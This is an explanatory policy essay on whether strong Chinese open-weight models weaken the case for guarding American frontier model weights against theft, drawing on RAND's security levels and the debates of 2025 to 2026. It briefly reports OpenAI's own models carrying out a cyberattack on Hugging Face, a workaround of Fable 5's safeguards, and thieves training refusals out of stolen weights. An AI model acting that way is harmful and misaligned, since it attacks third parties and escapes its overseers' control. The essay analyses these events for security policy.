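# How competitive Chinese open-weight models affect the case for guarding American AI model weights

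## Model weights, Chinese open releases and the two reasons for guarding weights

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT consists mostly of these numbers, stored in a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the American companies with the strongest models, keep the weights of those models private and charge for access to the models. Several Chinese companies publish their weights instead. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, released the weights of its model R1 for anyone to download, and Chinese laboratories have since kept publishing models that are months behind the best American ones.

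People who want American companies to guard their weights more closely have often argued that theft would give China a decisive advantage. That argument is harder to defend when Chinese companies openly release strong models of their own.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps, so other people can use it only through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Many people call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the developers usually withhold the training code and data. Someone who downloads R1 gets the trained model but not everything used to make it. Developers also have unreleased models, which they may use internally but have not offered to the public.

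### What a copied file contains, and what it lacks

Model weights attract thieves because running a model costs far less than training one. The weights are the product of training, which for a leading model takes large quantities of chips, data and expert labour. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs and, according to RAND, needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and computing power to run it. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750 words. At that price, the sum reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for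 more than 11 trillion words of output. These figures are for an older generation of models.

A stolen copy of the weights is not enough on its own to run a model at scale or to build its successor. Half a cent per thousand tokens is the price of running a model on chips that somebody already has. To serve millions of users with a stolen model, a government would need data centres full of those chips and engineers able to make the model run well on unfamiliar equipment. Adaptation time is the delay before a stolen model runs well at scale. The thief also gets only the model as it stood on the day of the theft, without the staff, data and training methods that will produce the next one, and so must steal again or learn to train models to keep up.

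A thief can also run a stolen model without its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harm. Some safeguards, such as monitoring and account bans, exist only on the developer's own service. Others, such as trained refusals of dangerous requests, are in the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can train them away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give companies a reason to deploy their models carefully.

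### Theft, distillation and lost secrets

Capability can leak out of a laboratory by three routes, and a defence that closes one of them may do nothing for the others.

Weight theft means copying a closed model's weights without permission, whether by breaking into a system or with an insider's help. The thief gets the model itself. Frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND notes that this makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent.

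Distillation means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). The imitator needs the teacher's answers but not its weights, and has to supply the chips and do the training. The result is a new model that resembles the teacher in some respects. RAND's list of attacks on weights includes distillation because it covers mimicry as well as copying, but it is better to separate the two when considering China. Even if a company secured its weights completely, a customer could still reproduce some of its model's capabilities by sending its chatbot millions of questions and training on the answers. How much of China's progress came about this way is disputed.

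The remaining route is the loss of algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training or running models more effective. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report on weights, reports that for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency per year. A laboratory that learns a rival's methods can therefore do with its existing chips what would otherwise take many more.

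Such secrets are also harder to protect than weights. Engineers can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, but methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force that wants American laboratories to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states, remarked that a secret may amount to a couple of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways methods could leak, and the experts they consulted considered the human ones, such as careless conversation and recruited insiders, highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. A thief who has the weights can also learn something from them about the methods used to produce them.

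### RAND's security levels

Most of the vocabulary for discussing weight security comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and studied public records of real attacks. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before it reaches the building, reading the stray signals that electronics give off, or an armed break-in. Sophisticated tools can be cheap. The report mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

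The authors then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and estimated with the experts how feasible each attack was for each class. Each security level corresponds to one class, and a system reaches that level if it can probably withstand attackers of that class.

| Level | Attackers whom the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately |
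| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | The world's leading state hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | Those same organisations, in most of the operations to which they give top priority |

The step from SL3 to SL4, where the attacker becomes a capable state, matters most for the argument about China. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and deploy.

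RAND listed considerations for whoever has to decide which level a model needs, but did not assign levels to models itself. One consideration was whether comparable capabilities are already available by other means. This was a minor remark in a long technical report, but the sceptics' case now depends on it.

No public audit shows what security level the laboratories have reached, so the available estimates come from people who have dealt with them. In May 2025 Thiergart's personal estimate was that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A year later *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the protection of internal models, put them at roughly SL3. The latest estimate dates from December 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State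 Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

These are informal judgements, and the difference between "roughly SL3" and "just below SL3" is probably within their margin of error. None of them implies that security at the companies in general would stop a determined state. Mehta reports that Anthropic itself, in its August 2026 risk report, described its security as insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

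### The public record on theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. None appears to have become public in the year since, and press coverage in December 2026 still describes theft as something that might happen.

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral, and both leaked through people who had received the files with permission. Other incidents exposed something short of the weights. A hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about the company's technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access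 to reach Mythos Preview, a model that the company had offered only to selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which lists these incidents, does not mention any copying of the model's weights. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*), which was a failure to control what models do rather than a failure to protect their weights.

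The absence of publicly known thefts offers little reassurance. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and skilled intruders often stay inside a network for years before anyone notices. A thief who released a stolen model to the public would run some risk of exposure, because researchers are developing tests of whether one model descends from another. A spy agency that kept the model for its own use would run much less risk. The record is therefore almost as consistent with one or two thefts that nobody has admitted or discovered as it is with none.

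### What Chinese laboratories have published

The record of Chinese releases is far easier to establish because open releases are public. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and performed comparably to OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed model, on several tests. In April Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, published the Qwen3 family with open weights. By August a Qwen model ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its flagship model of September 2025, closed and offered it only through its own services. Not all Chinese models are open-weight, then, and a Chinese company can stop publishing its best models at any time.

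Chinese releases in 2026 included DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI, also of Beijing. GLM-5.2 was in use by July. Hugging Face used it to analyse the attack by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines so that neither the attacker's data nor the passwords and keys in it had to leave the company. Because the model's weights were open, Hugging Face didn't need Zhipu's approval, and Zhipu could not have switched the model off.

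Hosting sites can remove any openly released model, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can pass them on. RAND concluded that once a developer has published a model, guarding particular copies of it no longer has any security value. The capabilities that closed models have and published ones lack are still worth guarding. One way to estimate the size of that advantage is to measure the gap in months between an American model's release and the release of the first Chinese model to match it on a stated test. Researchers think that China's embrace of open weights is helping to close this gap, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

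### Two reasons for guarding weights

The national-lead case starts from the premise that the United States is ahead of China in AI and that its economic and military position depends partly on staying ahead. If China stole the weights, it would immediately have what American companies spent years and large sums of money building, so on this view the weights must be kept from China.

The safety case for guarding weights is that some models can help their users cause grave harm, and the measures that restrain such users work reliably only while the model stays on its developer's machines. Dangerous weights must therefore be kept from anyone who would use them irresponsibly, whichever country leads in AI.

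People often make both arguments at once, and for a long time there was little reason to separate them, since both support better security. But they concern different thieves. The national-lead case is about China, which only SL4 or SL5 would keep out, while the safety case is also about criminals and terrorists, against whom SL3 already offers some protection. The Chinese releases also affect the two arguments differently. If China can build nearly equal models without stealing, the national-lead case loses much of its force. The safety case doesn't depend on China's position, but criminals and terrorists can download the Chinese models too, which leaves open whether the safety case still holds if the national-lead case weakens.

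## The case that theft would cost the United States its lead

The best-known argument that theft would cost the United States its lead predates the Chinese models that have cast doubt on it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made it in June 2024, seven months before DeepSeek-R1, in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his series on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. He thought AGI might be three or four years away, and that American laboratories were so poorly guarded that they would in effect be building it for the Chinese Communist Party.

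Aschenbrenner compared the theft of a finished model's weights to Nazi Germany receiving an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. He thought the models of 2024 were worth much less than that, because China would gain little from GPT-4 without the recipe behind it. He most feared a theft after an American laboratory had built a model that could do AI research on its own. Copies of that model could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in a runaway process known as an intelligence explosion. He warned that "any lead the US had would vanish" if someone stole the weights at that point, because the thief could start the same process even from far behind.

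This argument was about a model that nobody had yet built, so the Chinese releases of 2025 and 2026 do not refute it. It was urgent because good security takes time, and a laboratory that waits until it has a model worth stealing will have started too late. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that laboratories could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need the government's help.

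### The lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner wanted the lead for safety as well as for power. A lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin for making superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safe. It could, for example, spend an extra six months researching how to control such systems, or give officials time to respond to newly invented weapons. If the lead were only one or two months, the United States and China would race through the intelligence explosion and skip precautions.

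Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months, has since made a similar argument. It warns that close competition would push laboratories to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. This is still an argument about the national lead, because the margin for caution exists only while the United States is ahead.

A lead gives a country room to be cautious, but somebody still has to choose caution. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that a government racing for dominance would do so, and they think a national race would leave minimal time for caution. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They nonetheless agree with Aschenbrenner that keeping a lead would require securing the chips, the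 weights and the algorithmic secrets.

### Why Aschenbrenner put secrets before weights

Weights would matter most once AGI existed, but Aschenbrenner believed laboratories were already discovering the methods for building it. Those methods therefore needed protection from foreign states years before the weights did.

He estimated that better methods make training a little over three times as efficient each year, close to the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later reported. At that rate, two years of unpublished progress are equivalent to about ten times as much computing power, and four years to about a hundred times as much. He guessed that American export controls on chips had raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a leak of one year's new methods could cancel their effect.

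Withholding a single result can also mislead a rival. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements on graphite, a material that can help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly, with no published figures to check against, and the German bomb project turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thought that AI laboratories could keep such secrets too. Perhaps only dozens of people need the details of a given breakthrough, and trading firms already protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

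Later events have weakened this part of the argument. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and he named reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, among the methods most worth hiding. Within seven months, DeepSeek had published R1, a model it trained largely by reinforcement learning to reason through problems step by step. Either the secrets leaked, as he had warned, or Chinese researchers found another way to build such a model. Better protection for weights alone would probably not have prevented either. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* now rates the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately, using a different version of RAND's scale for each.

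### The argument in numbered premises

Put as a series of steps, the national-lead case runs as follows:

1. American laboratories hold a substantial lead over Chinese ones.
2. The lead matters strategically.
3. China can steal the weights of the leading American models.
4. China can use the weights it steals.
5. Theft would therefore erase the lead or reverse it.

Chinese progress bears most directly on the claim that the US lead is substantial. Even people who want stronger security now describe the lead modestly. In the months after R1's release, Covino and Delaney's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cited estimates of seven to ten months. In April 2026, Mahmood's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* called the lead "slight". In June, GLM-5.2 raised new questions about how fast China was closing the gap, according to Axios'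 *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A "substantial" lead now has to mean a lead of months, and the harder question is whether that is enough to matter strategically.

China's ability to steal the weights depends on American security and has little to do with how good Chinese models are. That security is probably not good enough to stop a capable state. The best-documented theft for China's benefit was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets. Ding copied source files into a note-taking program on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The case is evidence of motive and of weak monitoring at a company with a good reputation for security. It is weaker evidence about weights, because his method would not work for terabytes of data.

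The argument also assumes that China would want to steal American model weights. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that the motive had been limited until recently but was growing. Leading models had begun to offer a tactical advantage in cybersecurity, and China could not try out Anthropic's Mythos, so it would have to steal the model to learn its capabilities. But Lohn also called China's incentives mixed. Chinese companies compete to spread cheap models that are good enough, and the Chinese government blocks American AI services and may fear hidden triggers in foreign models. That fear might make the government hesitate to build on a stolen American model, even if it studied the model closely.

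China's progress in AI makes it more plausible that it could use stolen weights. A laboratory that can build a model like Kimi K3 has engineers who could adapt a stolen one, whereas a country without an AI industry would have few people who knew how. The laboratory would still need chips to run the model. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario by AI Futures Project, a Chinese laboratory more than six months behind obtains the weights of the best American model and quickly puts its resources into fine-tuning it. The scenario assumes this speed, but the assumption is more reasonable for China in 2026 than it would be for most other countries.

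The claim that theft would cost the United States its lead could mean that China would catch up or that it would pull ahead, and these outcomes need different support. Copying a model's weights can bring China level with the American developer, which still has the original. To pull ahead, China would also have to do more with the model than the developer does. Aschenbrenner argued that it might do so by building data centres faster and with less caution. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) likewise cites China's energy supply and its willingness to build at scale. If a shortage of chips holds China back, theft is likely to narrow or erase the American lead, but not reverse it.

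In a chapter on a proposed tamper-resistant device for storing and running models, Gekker and colleagues write that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". They do not explain how they reached this estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with a gap of months, since theft cannot erase more of a lead than exists. The estimate makes more sense as a measure of the research that China would not have to repeat, or as a forecast that the lead will grow. Some of Gekker's group work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI laboratories, and they disclose that it may benefit if people follow their recommendations.

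Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a report that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. If they are right, China may have had several leading American models and still not reached the frontier, which would count against the idea that one theft would erase the American lead. This is only a rumour, though, and a theft of chatbots in 2024 would be weak evidence about the effect of stealing an automated researcher.

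### Unreleased models as the main target

Covino and Delaney argued in 2025 in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that unreleased American models make up more of what is worth stealing as Chinese laboratories match released ones more quickly. They expected unreleased models to become attractive targets, especially those that help with AI research. A Chinese laboratory could also use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones. With the weights, it could do this training, called distillation, on its own machines, without using fake accounts or risking a ban.

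AI Frontiers argues that a country that steals only released models will always be behind, because the company that made them already has newer, unreleased ones. To reach the frontier, the country must steal a model soon after it is trained.

The further unreleased American models are ahead of released ones, the more time Chinese laboratories would save by stealing them. *Under the Radar*, a mid-2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, estimates that unreleased models were about two months ahead of the public frontier early that year. If Chinese laboratories take seven months to match a released model, stealing its unreleased successor would save them about nine months. The extra two months would be a modest gain if the model is merely a better chatbot, but could be a large one if AI research is speeding up.

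The institute also worries that the American government may not have access to these models either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the controls named those two models and, according to reports the institute cites, did not cover a successor that finished training later that month. A thief who took such a model could have better hacking tools than the people defending American networks. The stolen model would be unfinished, since staff normally spend weeks preparing a new model for public release and making it cheaper to run. But part of that preparation is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which a hostile government would gladly skip.

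### Whether a narrow lead deserves more protection

A single theft can erase a short lead, while a country with a long lead may still have several generations of models in reserve. Each month of a short lead is therefore worth more. This is the best answer to sceptics who accept much of the case but consider it out of date because they think a lead of a few months is hardly worth an expensive defence.

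The argument that protection matters more as the lead shrinks depends on how a lead's value grows with its length. If every month is worth the same, losing a six-month lead does a quarter of the damage of losing a 24-month lead, and protection should matter less as the gap closes. Perhaps the first months are worth more, because being slightly ahead is much better than being level. Each month of a short lead is then worth more, as the argument claims, but losing all of a short lead still does less damage than losing all of a long one.

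Suppose that being ahead becomes a lasting advantage only once the lead reaches some minimum, and that the United States leads by seven months. If China steals the newest released model, the United States keeps only the two-month lead it has in unreleased models. The theft is decisive only if the minimum is between two and seven months. If the minimum is higher, the United States had no lasting advantage to lose, and if it is lower, the United States still has one. With a 24-month lead, the range would have been two to 24 months. A shrinking lead therefore makes a theft less likely to be decisive, unless there is reason to think the minimum is low. Theft of an unreleased model could be decisive even if the minimum were below two months, which is another reason to guard those models most closely.

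Aschenbrenner wrote that even months of lead in superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage, but he wanted a year or two for safety. A gap of about half a year may be enough for the military advantage, but it already falls short of both the lead he wanted for safety and Anthropic's target. Little safety margin is left to protect, so for anyone who wants the lead mainly for safety, guarding weights today is a way to make a longer lead possible later.

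Security measures that slow research also use up a larger share of a narrow lead. Aschenbrenner answered the objection that strict measures would slow American research by arguing that keeping 90 percent of the speed is better than losing the whole advantage to theft. A laboratory working at 90 percent speed loses 1.2 months of progress in a year, which is 5 percent of a two-year lead but about 17 percent of a seven-month one. His argument is still persuasive if theft is likely and would be ruinous, but less so if theft would only give China sooner what it is about to build anyway.

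### Decisive advantage and useful gain

Much of the disagreement is about what a lead can achieve. A decisive advantage would let its holder impose terms on rivals who could not recover. A useful gain saves money or time, or improves a country's weapons for a while, but the competition continues. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) is clearly describing a decisive advantage when he warns that if China developed advanced AGI first, perhaps through espionage, it could gain "a strategic monopoly on global power".

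An intelligence explosion could create such an advantage, because a few months' head start might grow into an enormous difference in ability. Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. The America First Policy Institute cites figures from Anthropic, whose staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, with AI writing more than 80 percent of it. But more code doesn't necessarily mean faster research, and a head start grows only if each generation of models speeds up the development of the next by enough.

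Cyberwarfare is another possible route. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, suggests that the balance of power could shift decisively if whoever has the best model can hack anyone who defends with a weaker one. If AI instead helps defenders find and fix flaws first, cyberwarfare will matter less. Lohn told the commission that it was not yet clear whether attackers or defenders would benefit.

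Even a very large lead in AI might not be decisive. Barnett and Scher note that superintelligence might fail to overcome nuclear deterrence, for instance because it could not prevent a rival from striking back. Rivals might also resort to sabotage or war before the leader could finish the technology it needed. Anthropic emphasizes staying ahead, but it rejects the image of a race with a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage.

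Theft still does harm in a contest of that kind. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If China had stolen the model that month, its hackers could have searched for the same flaws while developers were still fixing them. But such a head start ends anyway once a Chinese laboratory builds a comparable model, and the sooner that happens, the less a thief gains by stealing one.

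## The case that little is left to steal

A thief who copies an American model gains only the difference between that model and the best one the thief could have used anyway. Sceptics of the national-lead case think this difference is small for China. They can make three independent arguments: that China already has models nearly as good, that any American lead will disappear within months whether or not anyone guards the weights, and that China has cheaper ways than theft to get the same capability.

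No single author seems to have combined the three into an argument about weight theft. Most of the material comes from related debates over whether the United States should tolerate open-weight models and whether it should restrict foreigners' access to closed ones. The closest thing to a direct statement is one sentence in Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* Banerjee doubted that an attacker could sell a stolen model to another government for $100 million or more, partly because frontier weights "aren't that valuable on the margin" if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The remark concerns resale value and assumes a shorter gap than most estimates. Banerjee also thought that an unreleased model could be well worth stealing if it sped up AI research.

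### Models China already has

If a Chinese laboratory has a model that can do nearly everything the best American model can, the Chinese state can use that model and would gain little from stealing the American one. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, wrote that open models already matched commercial ones on most tasks. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) estimated that Chinese models offered about 90 percent of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

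Grogan was asking whether companies such as OpenAI are worth what investors pay for them, and Brookings was explaining why developers around the world choose Chinese models. Neither was discussing theft. "Nearly as good" is a sensible standard for their purposes, since a firm that wants a program to answer customers' emails can do without the last 10 percent, but a thief wants exactly that missing part. Capability also has no agreed unit, and the shortfall may be largest in the tasks that matter most to a spy agency. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in a British and American government test of hacking ability, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20.

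The claim that China already has comparable models applies to closed models as well as open ones, so Alibaba's closed flagship counts as much as DeepSeek's open releases. A model that nobody outside a Chinese laboratory has seen would count too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good", though outsiders have no way to check.

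China may stop offering its best models as free downloads. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, found that the Chinese government was moving towards a system in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, also thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If they were withdrawn, China would still have little reason to steal American weights, though researchers would find it harder to tell how good Chinese models were. But criminal groups and governments without an AI industry can use only the Chinese models that are published, so they would have more reason to steal American ones.

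Cheung and Wang also report that leading Chinese AI founders say their country is roughly two years behind the United States because it has less computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. If the founders are right, China still has plenty to gain from theft, which counts against the sceptics.

### Leads that expire

Someone who thinks China is well behind can still doubt the value of guarding weights if they expect the lead to disappear soon anyway. If Chinese laboratories take seven months to match each American model, a copy stolen on the day of release gives China an advantage for at most seven months, and a copy stolen five months later gives it one for at most two. Even perfect security would therefore protect each model's lead for only seven months.

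The security researcher Bruce Schneier made a similar point about restrictions on access in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*. In June 2026 he estimated that other frontier models were at most a few months behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and that open ones were less than a year behind, so a ban could delay the problem only briefly. In *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, an article from the same month, Tarah Wheeler of the consulting firm TPO Group called it "myopic in the extreme" to think that no competitor would develop similar abilities. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for dangerous capabilities, had said in April that people should prepare for such capabilities to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months". An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues more broadly that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads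 in AI.

Some of this evidence is about competition among American companies. In June, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, which reduced Anthropic's lead but not America's. Graham's range also extends to two years, the same lead Aschenbrenner wanted for safety.

Another weakness in the argument is that the United States can keep its lead even though each model's advantage expires, because American laboratories keep releasing new models. If China always takes seven months to match the latest one, it is always seven months behind. Stealing a single model would let China catch up only until the next American release, but a spy with lasting access to a laboratory could take every new model as it appeared and keep China from falling behind again. The short life of each model's advantage is therefore a reason to worry less about a single theft,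 but not about lasting access.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, host Luisa Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once newer models appear. Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, agreed that this was relevant to competition between countries, but he thought a stolen model might still put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A gain that large is more plausible for a country that cannot train such models itself than for China.

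Schneier thought even a short delay could be useful if governments spent it working out what to do together, although he saw no institution capable of organising that.

### Cheaper routes than theft

Stealing a leading model's weights is difficult and risky, so a government has little reason to try if it can get the same capability more easily and safely. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, a 2025 essay in favour of protecting weights, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage responded to two versions of this argument, the claims that DeepSeek had reproduced OpenAI's o1 for a few million dollars and that an imitator can distil a model instead of stealing it. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

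Grogan explains how DeepSeek kept its training costs down. The model underlying R1 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) but uses only 37 billion of them at each step, which greatly reduces the computation. DeepSeek also trained it with less precise numbers, which need less hardware. It published both techniques, so other laboratories can use them without stealing anything. A laboratory can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive stage of training. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu, quoted by SemiAnalysis, attributes all its gains to further training.

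However, Grogan overstates the saving. He compares R1's reported training cost of under $6 million with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. He concludes that DeepSeek spent about a thousandth of the expected sum. But the forecast was for models that nobody had yet built, and R1 matched o1, which already existed. Brundage adds that DeepSeek's total costs were much higher than the training cost alone.

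Schneier described another route, which requires no new model. A harness is the ordinary software that gives a model tools and controls how the model is used. A company in Prague used a much smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to replicate the few hacking abilities of Anthropic's models that outsiders could verify. Another group matched Fable 5's performance with several cheaper models working together. These results show that people can get some of a frontier model's abilities without its weights. A thief could put the same harness around a stolen model, though, and might get better results. Schneier thought Fable 5 stood out for how little expertise it required of its users. That advantage matters least to a state with its own expert hackers, so cheap substitutes are probably more useful to China than to amateurs.

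Whether theft is cheaper depends on what it costs to train a comparable model. Brundage cites reports that Stuxnet, a cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, cost around a billion dollars, and he expected training runs to cost more than that soon. At those prices, even a break-in as expensive as Stuxnet could cost less than training. Brundage wants stealing weights to cost much more than recreating them. The sceptics' evidence is partly good news for that goal, because a model that is cheap to recreate needs less protection to make theft a waste of money. He accepts that some weights may not be worth guarding, but he expects that others always will be, and laboratories need to develop the means of protecting them in advance.

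### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GLM-5.2

Events in June 2026 seemed to support the sceptics. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with stronger safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials apparently believed someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

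On June 13, the day after the order, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service. It published the weights on June 16, according to programmer Simon Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). The MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, and Zhipu advertised it as having "no regional limits". The German broadcaster DW reported that the Commerce Department lifted its controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security conditions.

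A foreign customer who lost Fable 5 on a Friday could therefore download a strong Chinese model the following Tuesday, and no American official could take it back. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and they recommend open-weight models as one hedge against losing it again. Even a brief restriction on an American service can thus push users towards Chinese models.

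The timing was probably a coincidence, since training a model with 753 billion parameters takes longer than four days. GLM-5.2 also did not clearly replace what foreign users had lost. Axios reported that it matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but the order had blocked only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so users had lost only what those two could do beyond Anthropic's other models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that a month later Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a leaderboard for one kind of coding, but the controls had ended by then.

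The episode is even weaker evidence about theft. The order restricted who could use the models on Anthropic's service, and the weights stayed where they were. A spy agency with its own copy of Mythos 5 could have kept using it while the order was in force, without the safeguards. The government could cut off foreign users only if nobody else had the weights, so officials who want to control access have a reason to want the weights guarded.

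Guarding weights also burdens different people than restricting access does. Chris Wysopal, a cofounder of the security company Veracode, suggested judging a restriction by whether it meaningfully reduces risk or mainly slows people trying to make systems safer. The June order took the models away from defenders as well as attackers. Weight security lets customers keep using a model as before, although it may slow the laboratory's own researchers.

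### The July 2026 defence of open weights

On July 24, eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, 25 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported that the letter later had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, and saw it as an attempt to dissuade the government from banning or limiting open-weight models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, questioned whether the companies were sincere. The letter does not mention China, and some signatories have a commercial interest in open models, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them.

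The signatories argued that American leadership depends on spreading AI throughout the economy, not on any single frontier model. They mentioned theft only in passing, warning that closed models "can be breached", and did not claim that a breach would be harmless. They advised organisations to reserve "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems", which implies that the most powerful models can still do things that cheaper ones cannot. OpenAI signed, which suggests that a company can accept all of this and still guard its best weights.

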